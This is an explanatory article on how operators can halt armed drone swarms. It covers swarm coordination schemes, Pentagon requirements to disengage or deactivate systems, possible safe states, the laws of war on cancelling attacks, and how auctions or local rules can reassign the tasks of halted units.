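# Stopping drone swarms and networked autonomous forces on command

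## What is a drone swarm, and who requires that it can be stopped?

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft, boats or ground vehicles that coordinate their actions to reach a common goal. Armed forces want swarms because a handful of people can direct many machines, and because a large coordinated group can search a wide area or overwhelm an air defence that can easily stop single attackers. The Pentagon requires that people can disengage or deactivate a military AI system when it behaves in unintended ways, and other governments have endorsed similar wording. Disengaging a system means making it break off an attack or hold fire while it keeps running, and deactivating it means leaving it unable to act until someone restarts it. A pilot flying one drone can do either with a switch and a working radio link. Both are harder with a swarm, because the command has to reach many receivers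 over links that fail and return during flight, and because the machines make decisions jointly.

Experts do not agree on a definition of a swarm. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), proposes a working definition of a swarm as a system of several robots in which the "robots coordinate their actions to work collectively towards the execution of a goal". The definition sets no minimum size, and some experts cited in the report accept two robots as a swarm, while others require at least 40. The 1,218 drones in Intel's light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics were not a swarm under this definition, because an external computer commanded each drone individually and the drones did not coordinate with each other.

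A salvo of 100 independent attack drones resembles the light show, because each drone flies its own route to its own target. If a defender shoots one down, the other 99 carry on as before. In a swarm, the remaining units (a unit is one drone, boat or vehicle) can take over the lost unit's task. This could make a swarm harder to stop, because a unit that drops out on its operator's order may look to its neighbours just like one that the enemy destroyed.

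A fleet of a hundred drones with a hundred pilots also differs from a swarm because the pilots do the coordinating, and each of them can stop one drone. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that when human operators do the work of the central controller, the group is arguably no longer a swarm. A piloted fleet also needs much more labour. They cite an estimate that it takes up to 168 people to keep one Predator, a large American surveillance and strike drone, in the air for 24 hours.

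An imaginary swarm of 100 armed quadcopters (small aircraft with four rotors) will serve as the example from here on. Each flies at 20 metres a second for 30 minutes, so it can cover at most 36 kilometres.

### Who decides what inside a swarm

Suppose the operator orders these quadcopters to attack eight military vehicles in a given area, without specifying which quadcopter attacks which vehicle. In *Commanding the Swarm*, Scharre (2015) distinguished four ways to organise these assignments, from the most centralised to the least.

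With a central controller, the units send their sensor data to one planner, which gives each unit its task. The planner matches quadcopters to vehicles, and each quadcopter's own software works out little more than how to fly there. In a swarm, the planner is itself one of the robots. A central planner can reach a good plan quickly, but it needs enough bandwidth to collect all the data and send instructions back. An enemy who destroys the planner can cripple the whole group. Designers can reduce this risk with a rule for which robot takes over. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give two examples, in which control passes to the robot with the lowest tail number or to the one flying highest.

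In a chain of leaders, the 100 quadcopters might form ten squads, each with one leader and nine followers. The operator, or a higher controller, gives each leader a sector, and the leader picks the follower that attacks. A squad can keep working if it loses its link to the operator or higher controller. But instructions pass through more steps on the way to the followers, and they take longer to arrive as the group grows.

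In a swarm that coordinates by agreement, no unit ranks above another. The units vote or hold an auction. In an auction, each quadcopter's software estimates how hard it would be for that quadcopter to attack a given vehicle, based for example on distance and remaining battery, and sends the estimate to the others as a bid. The lowest bid wins the task. Scharre suggests this form of coordination for swarms with little bandwidth between units. No single unit makes the decision, because the allocation results from the exchange of votes or bids.

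Behaviour can also emerge from local rules, as in a flock of birds. Each quadcopter might keep 15 metres from its nearest neighbour and head for the vehicle with the fewest others around it. The units would then spread over the eight vehicles without any unit computing a plan for the whole group. Such a swarm has no controller that an enemy could destroy or hijack, but Scharre warns that its specific actions may be unpredictable. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli find no general method for explaining how individual rules relate to the desired group behaviour. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to add a stopping rule to each unit and know in advance what the group will then do.

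Real designs are likely to mix these forms. A swarm might use a central planner when it has enough bandwidth and local rules when it doesn't, so the person who gives a stop command (any order to disengage or deactivate, sent to one unit, some or all) may not know which form is in use.

Scharre's list also combines two questions that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli separate, which are who receives the human's command and how the units then divide the work. In what they call ensemble-level control, the operator broadcasts a command to the whole group, and each unit determines how to carry it out. A swarm that allocates targets by auction can therefore still receive commands by broadcast. In another arrangement, each unit carries a library of pre-programmed behaviours and the human selects one, which could be a stop.

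### The radio links and the heartbeat

Designers choose separately how the messages travel. In a direct broadcast, the operator's transmitter sends one message on a channel that every unit monitors. That message can reach all 100 quadcopters if each is within range and no hill or building blocks the signal. Replies are harder because units that answer at the same moment interfere with one another unless the designers give each its own time slot.

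A fixed access point is a station, such as a Wi-Fi router or a mobile-phone mast, that relays every message, even one between two quadcopters flying side by side. The station can keep a list of connected units, which makes them easier to count. A unit outside the station's coverage has no link, and if the station is lost, all units are cut off.

In a mesh network, units relay each other's messages. If each radio has a range of 500 metres, a message can reach a quadcopter 5 kilometres away in ten hops. Relaying adds traffic. In the simplest scheme, each unit repeats every new message once, so if all 100 quadcopters send one message each, the network carries up to 10,000 transmissions. A mesh can also split when the units linking two parts of it fly away or crash, and the two parts then keep operating without contact with each other.

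Engineers detect failed links with a heartbeat, a short message repeated at fixed intervals to show that the sender and link still work. If the operator's station sends one every second, a quadcopter's software might declare a lost link after three seconds of silence, meaning that the quadcopter no longer receives messages from its operator. The quadcopter has flown 60 metres by then. A shorter limit would catch real failures sooner but raise more false alarms when the signal fades briefly. A jammer, a hill and a power cut at the operator's station all produce the same silence, so the silence alone doesn't identify the cause. Each unit can also send heartbeats back to the operator, but this adds still more traffic.

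Robots with cameras can coordinate without radio by adjusting to the neighbours they see, as fish in a school do. Scharre counts this as a strength because an enemy cannot jam communication that does not use radio. But it also makes the swarm harder to stop, since jamming that blocks the operator's commands would leave the swarm's coordination intact, and the attack could continue.

### The wording of the requirement

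The shortest statement of the stopping requirement is in the five ethical principles for AI that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. Under the "governable" principle, the Pentagon commits to building AI capabilities that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Because either disengaging or deactivating is enough, a swarm that holds its fire on command but stays in the air meets the requirement, as does one that lands.

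The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and other states have since endorsed, is not legally binding. It mentions disengagement or deactivation only as an example of how a state might respond when a deployed system shows unintended behaviour.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, contains the detailed rules and makes the 2020 principles part of weapons policy. It is an internal Pentagon policy that applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

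The clause on limits requires testing to give sufficient confidence that the weapon completes its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that fit the intentions of commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". Such limits suit swarms, since they don't require a path for each drone. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli relate that when the US Air Force began to test Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from aircraft, someone requested a flight plan for every drone. The planners had to learn to think of a box in which the drones find their own paths. But the clause contains no figures, so a limit may have no effect. A time limit of 30 minutes would not restrict the imaginary swarm, whose quadcopters cannot fly for longer than that.

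The Department of Defense also requires an interface with transparent feedback on the state of the system and "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". Operator-supervised autonomous weapons must be designed so that operators can intervene and terminate engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, even after a failure. Only this category has an explicit requirement that the stop come in time. Other autonomous weapons are still subject to the governable principle and the clause on deactivating functions, but neither sets a deadline. Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against materiel targets are exempt from the senior review that the Directive otherwise requires for autonomous weapons. In that review, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding, though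 the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The Directive's 2023 edition covers lost communications less fully than the 2012 edition did. Under the 2012 edition, if communications degraded or failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform was not to select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected. This did not require a halt, since the weapon could still attack a target chosen earlier. The 2023 edition has no equivalent clause and mentions communications degradation and jamming only in the glossary, as possible causes of failure. Its definitions partly replace the old clause, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets once the link is lost would count as autonomous and would normally need the senior review. The Directive leaves it to designers to decide what a unit should do when it loses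 its link.

The glossary also qualifies the duty to minimise failures, defining it as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. The definition explicitly excludes achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A designer could therefore defend a swarm that is somewhat harder to stop by arguing that a more cautious one would abandon its mission too often.

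The 2023 wording of the Directive may soon change, or may have changed already. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), of 5 June, gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to issue an update, until 3 September 2026, with a review every year after that. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the update is to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities, and the memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A weapon that ignores a stop command would hardly meet that description, but the phrase is about obedience in general and would be a poor substitute for a clause on how to end an engagement.

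### One system or a hundred?

These texts refer to "systems", and the 2023 Directive never uses the word "swarm". The Department of Defense comes closest to the subject when it mentions "networked defense" of installations and platforms, and when it requires testing to include an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". The second phrase could well cover behaviour that arises between units, but it does not require anyone to test the units together.

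The imaginary swarm could count as one system or as 100. Suppose a stop command reaches 97 of the quadcopters. If each quadcopter is a system, the operator has deactivated 97 systems and failed with three. If the swarm is the system, the operator has not deactivated it, and three armed aircraft are still flying under its orders. The same ambiguity affects the words "unintended behavior" in the governable principle. Twelve quadcopters might converge on one vehicle because each correctly followed its own rule. If each quadcopter is a system, none has shown unintended behavior and there is nothing to stop. The definition also determines what the Directive covers, because unarmed platforms are exempt. An unarmed scout that finds targets for armed quadcopters is part of a weapon system if the swarm is the system, but exempt if each aircraft is its own system.

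The text is firmer about who can be an operator. The 2023 edition dropped the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon, but Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the edition defines an operator as a person. A leader drone in a chain of leaders therefore cannot be the operator whose input allows an engagement to continue.

In 2016, the chair's summary of United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons noted that it was unclear how people could keep meaningful control over the use of force with swarms. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, who cite this summary, argue that swarming can, but need not, lead to a loss of control. They also argue that control must shift from the single robot to the swarm as a whole, which fits the second reading better.

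### What armed forces have fielded by late 2026

In 2020, UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms*, a short companion to the longer report, listed the main military swarm projects of the time, including a Chinese swarm of 56 boats, the Turkish Kargu drone and Perdix. None was said to have reached the operational stage. Developers had tested in laboratories or in controlled airspace. Large demonstrations, such as Harvard researchers' 2014 swarm of 1,000 simple robots, show that coordination software can work when nobody is jamming the radios or shooting at the robots, but they provide little evidence of how swarms would perform in combat.

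Since then Ukrainian forces have used small coordinated groups in battle, and there are reports of a test of a fully autonomous strike. Drones of every kind, including those that a pilot flies one at a time, account for about 70% of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, so the scale of the drone war there is not evidence of large swarms.

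In the United States, most of what is visible in 2026 is organisation and funding. The 2027 budget request includes the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has also held a prize challenge for software that lets a commander direct a swarm by voice, and in November it announced software meant to let one operator control different types of uncrewed systems. Neither the prize challenge nor the announcement shows that units in the field can use such software, let alone stop a swarm with it.

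Plans for a new command are at an even earlier stage. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the command as a concept and says the Pentagon has until 1 October 2027 to establish a pathway for it. In early December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported guidance meant to speed this up. The Army has a more concrete aim, to speed up the fielding of autonomous fires and several other autonomous systems by fiscal year 2028.

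An earlier decision may prove more important for stopping swarms. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs* describes a memo of 29 June that puts most drone programmes, together with "autonomy, artificial intelligence, and swarming software", under one portfolio manager, who is to set and enforce joint technical standards. For quadcopters from different manufacturers to obey the same stop command, someone has to define its format and require every manufacturer to build it in. The portfolio manager now has the authority to do both.

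## What does stopping a swarm mean?

Even with a common format for stop commands, the operator of the 100 quadcopters would have to choose what to order, because "stop" can mean anything from locking the weapons to blowing up the aircraft. Engineers use the term "safe state" for the condition a machine enters when it stops, though each of these states ends some dangers and creates others.

| Safe state | What it ends | What keeps running | Can the operator reverse it? | Danger it creates |
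|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Use of the weapon | Flight, search, tracking, exchange of target data | Yes, with one message | Armed aircraft stay over the area, and one mistaken message restarts the attack |
| Break off the attack | The approach to one target | Everything else, including attacks on other targets | Yes | The unit may turn to a worse target |
| Hover or loiter | Travel | Sensors, radio, and the weapon unless the order also covers it | Yes, while the battery lasts | The enemy can hit the unit more easily, and it must come down when the battery runs out |
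| Return | Presence in the area, after a delay | Flight, sensors, radio, and the weapon unless the order also covers it | Yes, while the battery lasts | Armed aircraft fly towards the operator's own side |
| Land and disarm | Flight and use of the weapon | Perhaps sensors and radio | Only if the unit can rearm itself and take off | The unit may land on people or a road, or the enemy may capture it |
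| Cut power | Everything that needs electricity | Nothing, but the explosive stays on board | Not in the air | The aircraft falls |
| Self-destruct | Everything | Nothing | No | Blast and falling fragments |

The table lists the orders by how much they shut down, from least to most. An order that shuts down more isn't always safer for bystanders. For example, a quadcopter that holds its fire above a market is safer for the shoppers than one that lands there.

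Holding fire is easy to confuse with breaking off an attack. A quadcopter ordered to hold fire may keep following a vehicle at 50 metres, ready to shoot as soon as the order lapses. One that has broken off its attack has turned away from that vehicle but may attack another a moment later. The distinction largely disappears for a loitering munition, because the aircraft is itself the weapon and can hold fire only by not hitting anything. Loitering munitions are small aircraft that circle until they or their operators find a target, then dive into it.

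A unit's battery determines how long it can hover and whether it can return. For example, a quadcopter with a 30-minute battery that has flown straight out for 20 minutes is 24 kilometres away, with enough charge to fly another 12. If ordered to return, it would come down halfway home, in an unplanned location. The quadcopter can get back only if the order comes within the first 15 minutes.

The effect of cutting the power depends on the machine. A ground vehicle halts, and a boat drifts, possibly into the path of other ships. Ignoring air resistance, a quadcopter flying at 100 metres falls for about four and a half seconds and hits the ground at more than 44 metres a second, up to 90 metres ahead of where it lost power. The impact may set off any explosive it carries.

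Accounts can differ on what happens to a weapon after it is stopped, even when the weapon is already in service. The Switchblade is an American loitering munition that soldiers launch from a tube. According to the reference entry *AeroVironment Switchblade*, the latest version of the smaller model, the Switchblade 300, can loiter for about 20 minutes, and the operator can destroy it in flight if it has found no target by the time the battery runs low. Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine* describes operators who call a Switchblade off and then recover it. The accounts may concern different models, but whether the weapon is destroyed in flight or recovered affects the safety of people below.

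Most of these states count as disengaging or deactivating a unit in the Pentagon's sense, but hovering and returning do not, because they affect only its movement. A quadcopter hovering with a live weapon 200 metres from a vehicle still threatens the people inside, so an order to hover should normally include an order to hold fire.

### What a stop order has to specify

A usable stop order specifies which functions must stop, which units must stop them, by what time, and how long the stop lasts. For example, an order might require all quadcopters north of a river to stop choosing and attacking targets within five seconds, but keep flying and relaying messages, until the operator releases them. If the order leaves out any of these details, the units will do whatever their designers assumed.

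Specifying which units to stop can be hard. Verbruggen explains in *The Question of Swarms Control* (2019) that the operator of a swarm steers the group or parts of it, not each unit separately. An operator who sees a school bus beside one of the eight target vehicles wants to stop the quadcopter attacking that vehicle, but may not know its number. Even if the operator knows it is number 37, an auction may have reassigned the vehicle to number 52 before the order arrives. An order can instead select units by area or task, but then each unit's software has to work out whether the order applies. A position error of 30 metres could make the software place a quadcopter on the wrong side of the river.

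A five-second deadline for stopping can start when the operator presses the button or when each unit receives the message. A quadcopter flying at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres in five seconds. If the message takes four seconds to reach the far end of the network, a deadline counted from receipt lets the last unit fly for nine seconds after the button press, or 180 metres. A fixed clock time such as 14:00:05 gives every unit the same deadline, but it requires synchronised clocks, and a unit that receives the order at 14:00:07 has already missed it.

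How long a hold lasts matters just as much. If it expires after ten minutes, the attack resumes without anyone making a new decision, perhaps after civilians have moved in. If it lasts until the operator releases it, a broken link can keep the units waiting until their batteries run out.

### Stopping the units and stopping the swarm

All 100 quadcopters could hold fire and still search the area and send vehicle positions to an artillery battery, and people would die because of what the swarm had found. Verbruggen includes unarmed swarms in the debate over human control because the intelligence they gather can lead to a deadly engagement. The same can happen inside a mixed swarm if scouts that have received a hold-fire order pass targets to armed units that have not. To end the shared activity, the order has to cover the exchange of target data as well as the weapons.

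Conversely, the shared activity can end while individual units carry on. If the operator closed the auction, no quadcopter would win a new target, but the eight that won the eight vehicles a minute earlier would still attack them. If the operator instead stopped only those eight quadcopters, the next auction might assign the vehicles to eight others, unless the order also withdrew the vehicles as targets.

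### Two tests of success

A successful stop has two natural definitions, and a stop can meet either one without meeting the other. It passes a ceasefire test if no unit uses force after a time T. It passes a roll-call test once the operator has confirmation that every unit is in a safe state.

Suppose T is noon. By 11:59:50, 97 quadcopters have locked their weapons and reported it. The other three have lost their radios. Two of them have crashed, and the third is hovering behind a hill with its weapon locked. Nothing fires after noon, so the stop passes the ceasefire test, but it fails the roll-call test. The operator cannot tell this situation from one in which three armed aircraft are still looking for targets, so troops may have to stay under cover until the last battery is flat.

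In another version of the example, all 100 quadcopters report locked weapons, the last at 12:00:20, so the roll call is complete. But number 61 received the order late and fired at 12:00:05, before its weapon locked, so the stop fails the ceasefire test. The two results can also differ later, if every unit reports a locked weapon but one attacks when the hold expires ten minutes afterwards.

Nobody can confirm at noon that the swarm has passed the ceasefire test, because the test covers everything that happens afterwards. With these quadcopters, the wait is at most 30 minutes from launch if they all stay in the air, but longer if some land early and save their batteries. A roll call can give an answer sooner, though it is only as reliable as the reports. A commander who wants to send medics into the area needs the roll call. For honouring a truce that begins at noon, the relevant test is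 whether anything fires after noon.

### Hard cases for both tests

A quadcopter receives an order to land while it is above a crowd. If it descends at once, it passes both tests, because it fires nothing and reports that it has landed, but it may injure the people underneath. Landing is safe only in some places, so a better order locks the weapon immediately and then sends the quadcopter to a clear landing site. With three minutes of battery left, it can reach sites up to 3.6 kilometres away, but with ten seconds left it can cover only 200 metres, and a rooftop may be the least bad choice.

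A unit that relays messages can cut off other units if it lands promptly. For example, a quadcopter above a ridge might link the operator to 20 others in the valley beyond. If it lands first, the operator can confirm that one unit has stopped but may lose contact with the other 20, perhaps before the stop command has reached them. The relay should lock its weapon and keep transmitting until the others have stopped. This works only if the designers have accepted "weapon locked, still flying" as a safe state.

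A total stop can be dangerous when a swarm is defending a ship. Suppose the operator sees quadcopters attacking a fishing boat by mistake and orders a total stop while enemy drones are 3 kilometres from the ship. The drones are closing at 50 metres a second, so they will arrive in one minute. If every quadcopter locks its weapon, the stop passes both tests, but the ship may sink. The operator would do better to end attacks on boats and keep the defence against incoming drones running. The swarm would then fail the ceasefire test as worded, because some units would still be using force after T. The test therefore makes sense only if the order states which uses of force must end.

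The roll-call test can give an odd result for a munition in its final dive because it counts destruction as a safe state. If the munition doesn't receive the stop command and hits its target, it is then in a safe state, and an operator who only counted units in safe states would record a success. The ceasefire test more sensibly counts the strike as a failure if the impact comes after T, but no design can pass that test if T comes too soon for the munition to turn away.

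### The last point of recall

Operators of some existing weapons can call off a dive. AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, calls this function wave-off. After cancelling the attack, the operator can send the munition against the same target or another one. Seapower, a naval magazine, describes operators using wave-off when non-combatants are too close to the target.

It is less clear how late the operator can intervene. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600*, the product page for the larger model, says that operators can abort the mission "at any time". ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020) says only that they can cancel an attack "within seconds of impact", and *AeroVironment Switchblade* puts the limit for the smaller model at a few seconds before impact. "At any time" cannot be true, because no aircraft can turn away in the last fraction of a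 second. A limit of seconds is plausible, but it means little without the munition's speed and the distance by which it must miss.

How late an operator can call off a diving quadcopter depends on its speed, the delays in seeing and responding, and the time it needs to swerve. In a rough calculation for a quadcopter diving at 20 metres a second, the video reaches the operator half a second late, the operator takes one and a half seconds to notice a child and press the button, and the command takes another half second to arrive. If the quadcopter can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared, swerving 20 metres off course takes √(2 × 20 / 5), or about 2.8 seconds. The total is 5.3 seconds, during which the quadcopter flies about 107 metres. If the child appears when the quadcopter is closer than that, the operator cannot prevent the hit. A munition diving at 60 metres a second would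 travel about 320 metres in the same time.

Wave-off also requires someone to be watching that munition's camera. If eight quadcopters dive at once and one operator checks their pictures in turn for two seconds each, the operator reaches the last picture after 14 seconds, by which time its quadcopter has flown 280 metres. More operators would shorten the wait. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) cites a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run robots safely: one for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one safety officer. But for 100 quadcopters with one weapon each, this comes to 201 people, which would defeat much of the purpose of having a swarm.

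### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

The law of armed conflict sometimes requires attackers to call off an attack. Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, they must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, as a hospital does. They must also do so if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

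Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, reads the rule as binding people at every level, and above all those who carry out an attack and learn something the planners did not know. He gives two examples from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. On 14 April, after a series of strikes on a convoy, planners began to doubt that it was military. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and cancelled all attacks when they learned that civilian vehicles were among the military ones. In the other case, a pilot who had already launched a weapon at an enemy radar noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into the woods. The duty can therefore continue after launch, for as long as someone can still redirect the weapon. The quadcopters would allow less time for such checks than the convoy operation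 did. Once they have flown for ten minutes, suspending the attack for 20 minutes while they stay in the air would drain their batteries and so cancel it.

With a swarm, it is unclear how many attacks there are to cancel. Boulanin and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, consider that an attack begins when someone activates the autonomous weapon. From then on, any person or object in its area that fits its target profile is in direct danger. On a rival view, an attack begins whenever the weapon detects or selects a target. The imaginary swarm would count as one attack under the first view and eight under the second, one for each vehicle.

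If a camera reveals that the fifth vehicle is an ambulance, both views require at least that the attack on it end. The order has to remove the ambulance from the target list of every unit, including those nowhere near it. Otherwise, even if the quadcopter diving at the ambulance is diverted, the next auction could send another. Whether the attacks on the other seven vehicles may continue depends on the cause of the error. If the software mistakes ambulances for military lorries, it may have misidentified those seven too, and the operator has good reason to suspend the whole attack.

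Excessive harm is harder to judge, because the military advantage may come only from the operation as a whole. Quéguiner discusses an argument that the crew carrying out an attack should therefore leave this judgement to the planners. In the example, planners want to destroy every bridge over a river to halt an enemy advance. Destroying one bridge achieves little, so the harm there may look excessive to the crew attacking it, even though it is acceptable for the whole operation. The same reasoning could apply to the eight vehicles if they formed a single air-defence battery. Quéguiner sees the logic but denies that it lets the crew follow orders blindly. A tank driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge must at least suspend fire until they can leave, or report them and ask for the order to be confirmed. In a swarm, the only picture of such civilians may come from the quadcopter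 nearest the target, and there may be nobody looking at that picture.

It is doubtful whether anything has then "become apparent" under the rule. Boulanin and colleagues stress that the law binds the people who use a weapon, not the weapon. If only a person's knowledge counts, a commander could avoid the duty by not looking, though other parts of Article 57 require constant care and verification of targets. Jensen (2020) argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law does not require human judgement in targeting, but that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the evidence comes from outside or from the weapon's own systems. He adds that states should test this ability when they review new weapons.

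Jensen also accepts that some attacks, such as a missile launch or a cannon shot, cannot be called back once they are under way. A designer might therefore argue that a swarm without a recall function is as lawful as a shell. The United Kingdom's declaration on ratifying the Protocol might seem to support this, because it limits the duty to cancel or suspend an attack to those with the authority and practical possibility to do so. Read alone, the declaration would reward designers for leaving out the recall function. But Article 57 also requires all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons. Quéguiner infers from this that a state must use the more precise weapons it already owns where practical, although he acknowledges that most legal writers disagree. If he is right, a force that owned swarms with and without a recall function would have to justify sending one without it into an area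 with civilians.

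## Is it safer to stop part of a swarm or all of it?

To call off one attack, an operator can stop only the quadcopters taking part in it (a partial stop) or all 100 (a total stop). A partial stop can also halt some functions and leave the rest running. Which type of stop is safer depends on what the operator knows about the fault and how the units still running react to neighbours that have stopped.

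A partial stop lets the mission continue and preserves any protection the swarm provides, as for the ship under attack by enemy drones. It also leaves cameras over the scene. If the operator halts 20 of 100 quadcopters, they can use the other 80 to check whether the 20 have broken off and to relay a second command if they haven't. A mistaken partial stop also does less harm, so an operator may be more willing to order one on weak evidence.

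The main advantage of a total stop is that the operator does not have to work out which units are faulty. Suppose five of the 100 quadcopters are faulty, and monitoring software flags 80% of faulty units but also 5% of healthy ones. Stopping only the flagged units would halt four faulty quadcopters and about five healthy ones, and leave one faulty quadcopter armed. Diagnosis also takes time. If the operator spends 20 seconds deciding which units to stop, each quadcopter flies another 400 metres. The fault may also be in a rule that all 100 quadcopters share, so that twelve of them converge on one vehicle even though each is working correctly.

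A total stop also leaves no unit to take over the attack, but only if it reaches every unit. If it reaches only 97 of 100, the stop is partial, and the other three may register the loss of their neighbours and hold a new auction among themselves for all eight vehicles. A US Army system has both a single-unit switch and a kill-all switch, so its operator still has to decide which to use.

### How a swarm replaces the units that stop

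Engineers design swarms to carry on when they lose units. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) tested a simulated search-and-rescue swarm in which the remaining robots redistributed the search, relay and response roles after some robots failed. The paper presents these runs as representative tests and makes no worst-case guarantee. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), real robots also reorganised after permanent failures and continued the mission with the remaining robots. This ability is useful in a rescue, but when an operator halts only part of an armed swarm, the remaining units can undo the effect of the order by taking over the halted units' roles.

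In the example of the 100 quadcopters and eight vehicles, the auction has assigned 20 quadcopters to the fifth vehicle, which the software has classed as a missile launcher, and ten to each of the other seven. The last ten are in reserve. At noon a camera shows that the fifth vehicle is a coach full of passengers, and the operator orders its 20 attackers to land and shut down. They obey and stop sending heartbeats. After three seconds without them, the software on the other units lists the 20 as lost and puts the coach up for auction again. The reserve is circling 600 metres away and wins with the lowest bids. It reaches the coach 30 seconds later, so the stop has protected the passengers for little more than half a minute.

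Every unit in this example has worked as designed. The operator could also halt the replacements, but the auction could then replace them with units attacking the other vehicles. With 20 attackers in each round, the operator would have to give five halt commands to stop the whole swarm.

Keeping the 20 quadcopters in the air with their radios on protects the coach only if they keep their claim on it without attacking, because then no other unit replaces them. If they report that they can no longer attack, the auction reopens just as if they had crashed. Even if they keep the claim, they have only ten minutes of charge left, so it lapses at 12:10 when their batteries run out, and the coach becomes a target again.

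A swarm without an auction can react the same way. Under the local rule described earlier, each quadcopter heads for the vehicle with the fewest other quadcopters around it. Once the 20 have landed, the coach has none around it, so more quadcopters head for it than before. If the 20 hovered beside the coach instead, and the others still counted them, they would keep the rest of the swarm away.

As with the ambulance, the order has to cancel the target for every unit, and should do so in the same message as the halt. If the cancellation comes five seconds later, the auction for that target will already have reopened.

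A cancelled task can return to a network because a quadcopter that missed the cancellation still has the coach on its list and may offer the task to its neighbours. Distributed databases have a similar problem when one computer misses a deletion and later copies the old record back to the others. Engineers solve it by keeping a marker, called a tombstone, which shows that the record was deleted and overrides older copies. Quadcopters could share a similar marker for a cancelled target, so that a unit arriving with an old list adopts the cancellation instead of reviving the attack.

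The coach can also return to the list as a new target. At 15 metres a second it travels 450 metres in 30 seconds, and a scout that finds it there may record it as a ninth vehicle. A cancellation that refers only to vehicle number five would not cover the new entry. The order could instead ban attacks within a circle around the coach's last known position, but the circle would have to grow to cover how far the coach might have driven. After one minute its radius would be 900 metres, and it might include some of the seven military vehicles. The operator would have to suspend attacks on those vehicles or find a unit that can keep the coach in view.

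Stopping a relay can set off movement as well as new attacks. *Failure-Tolerant Connectivity Maintenance for Robot Swarms* (Varadharajan, Adams and Beltrame, 2019) describes a method for building a chain of relay robots from a central robot to a distant target. When a relay stops responding, the robots on either side of it move towards each other until they regain contact. In simulation, the swarm still reached its targets when up to 70% of the robots in the chains failed. If the quadcopters used this method with a radio range of 500 metres, shutting down one relay might make its two neighbours each fly 250 metres towards the gap, perhaps into airspace the operator wanted clear.

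The same method includes a more orderly way to end part of the swarm's work. If the central robot's software predicts that there are too few robots for all the targets, the robot broadcasts an instruction to dismantle one chain. The robots in that chain then move back towards the centre, and the outermost one reports when it has arrived. This single instruction ends the task and withdraws the robots together, as an order to spare the coach should.

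### Units that stop moving but keep signalling

Researchers have approached the question of whether a stopped unit should keep transmitting by studying accidental failures. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) reports that Winfield and Nembrini (2006) studied robots that used a simple rule, the alpha algorithm, to travel as a group, and found that a robot's partial failure caused more trouble than its total failure.

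The rule keeps the group together by having each robot count the neighbours within radio contact and turn back if the count falls too low. A robot that loses all power drops out of the count, and the others leave it behind. But if only its motors fail and its radio still works, it stays in the count, so its neighbours keep turning back towards it and the group is held in place.

Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, used a reliability model and trials in which they deliberately introduced failures. They concluded that with the worst kind of partial failure, a swarm's reliability falls quickly as it grows, contrary to the common assumption that more robots make a swarm more robust. As an illustration, if each robot had a 1% chance of becoming an anchor during a mission, and one anchor were enough to hold up the group, the chance of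 a hold-up would be about 10% with ten robots and 63% with 100.

The effect of losing part of a swarm depends on the surroundings and the task. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) compared swarms of 5, 10 and 20 robots, with sensor or motor faults in 20%, 40% or 60% of them. In open space, a motor failure could cripple a robot but had little or no effect on the others. In confined spaces, robots stuck in corridors blocked the way. Faulty robots also held others back when the swarm had to maintain links to a fixed point. Some failures helped, because robots that broke down outside the corridors reduced traffic inside them.

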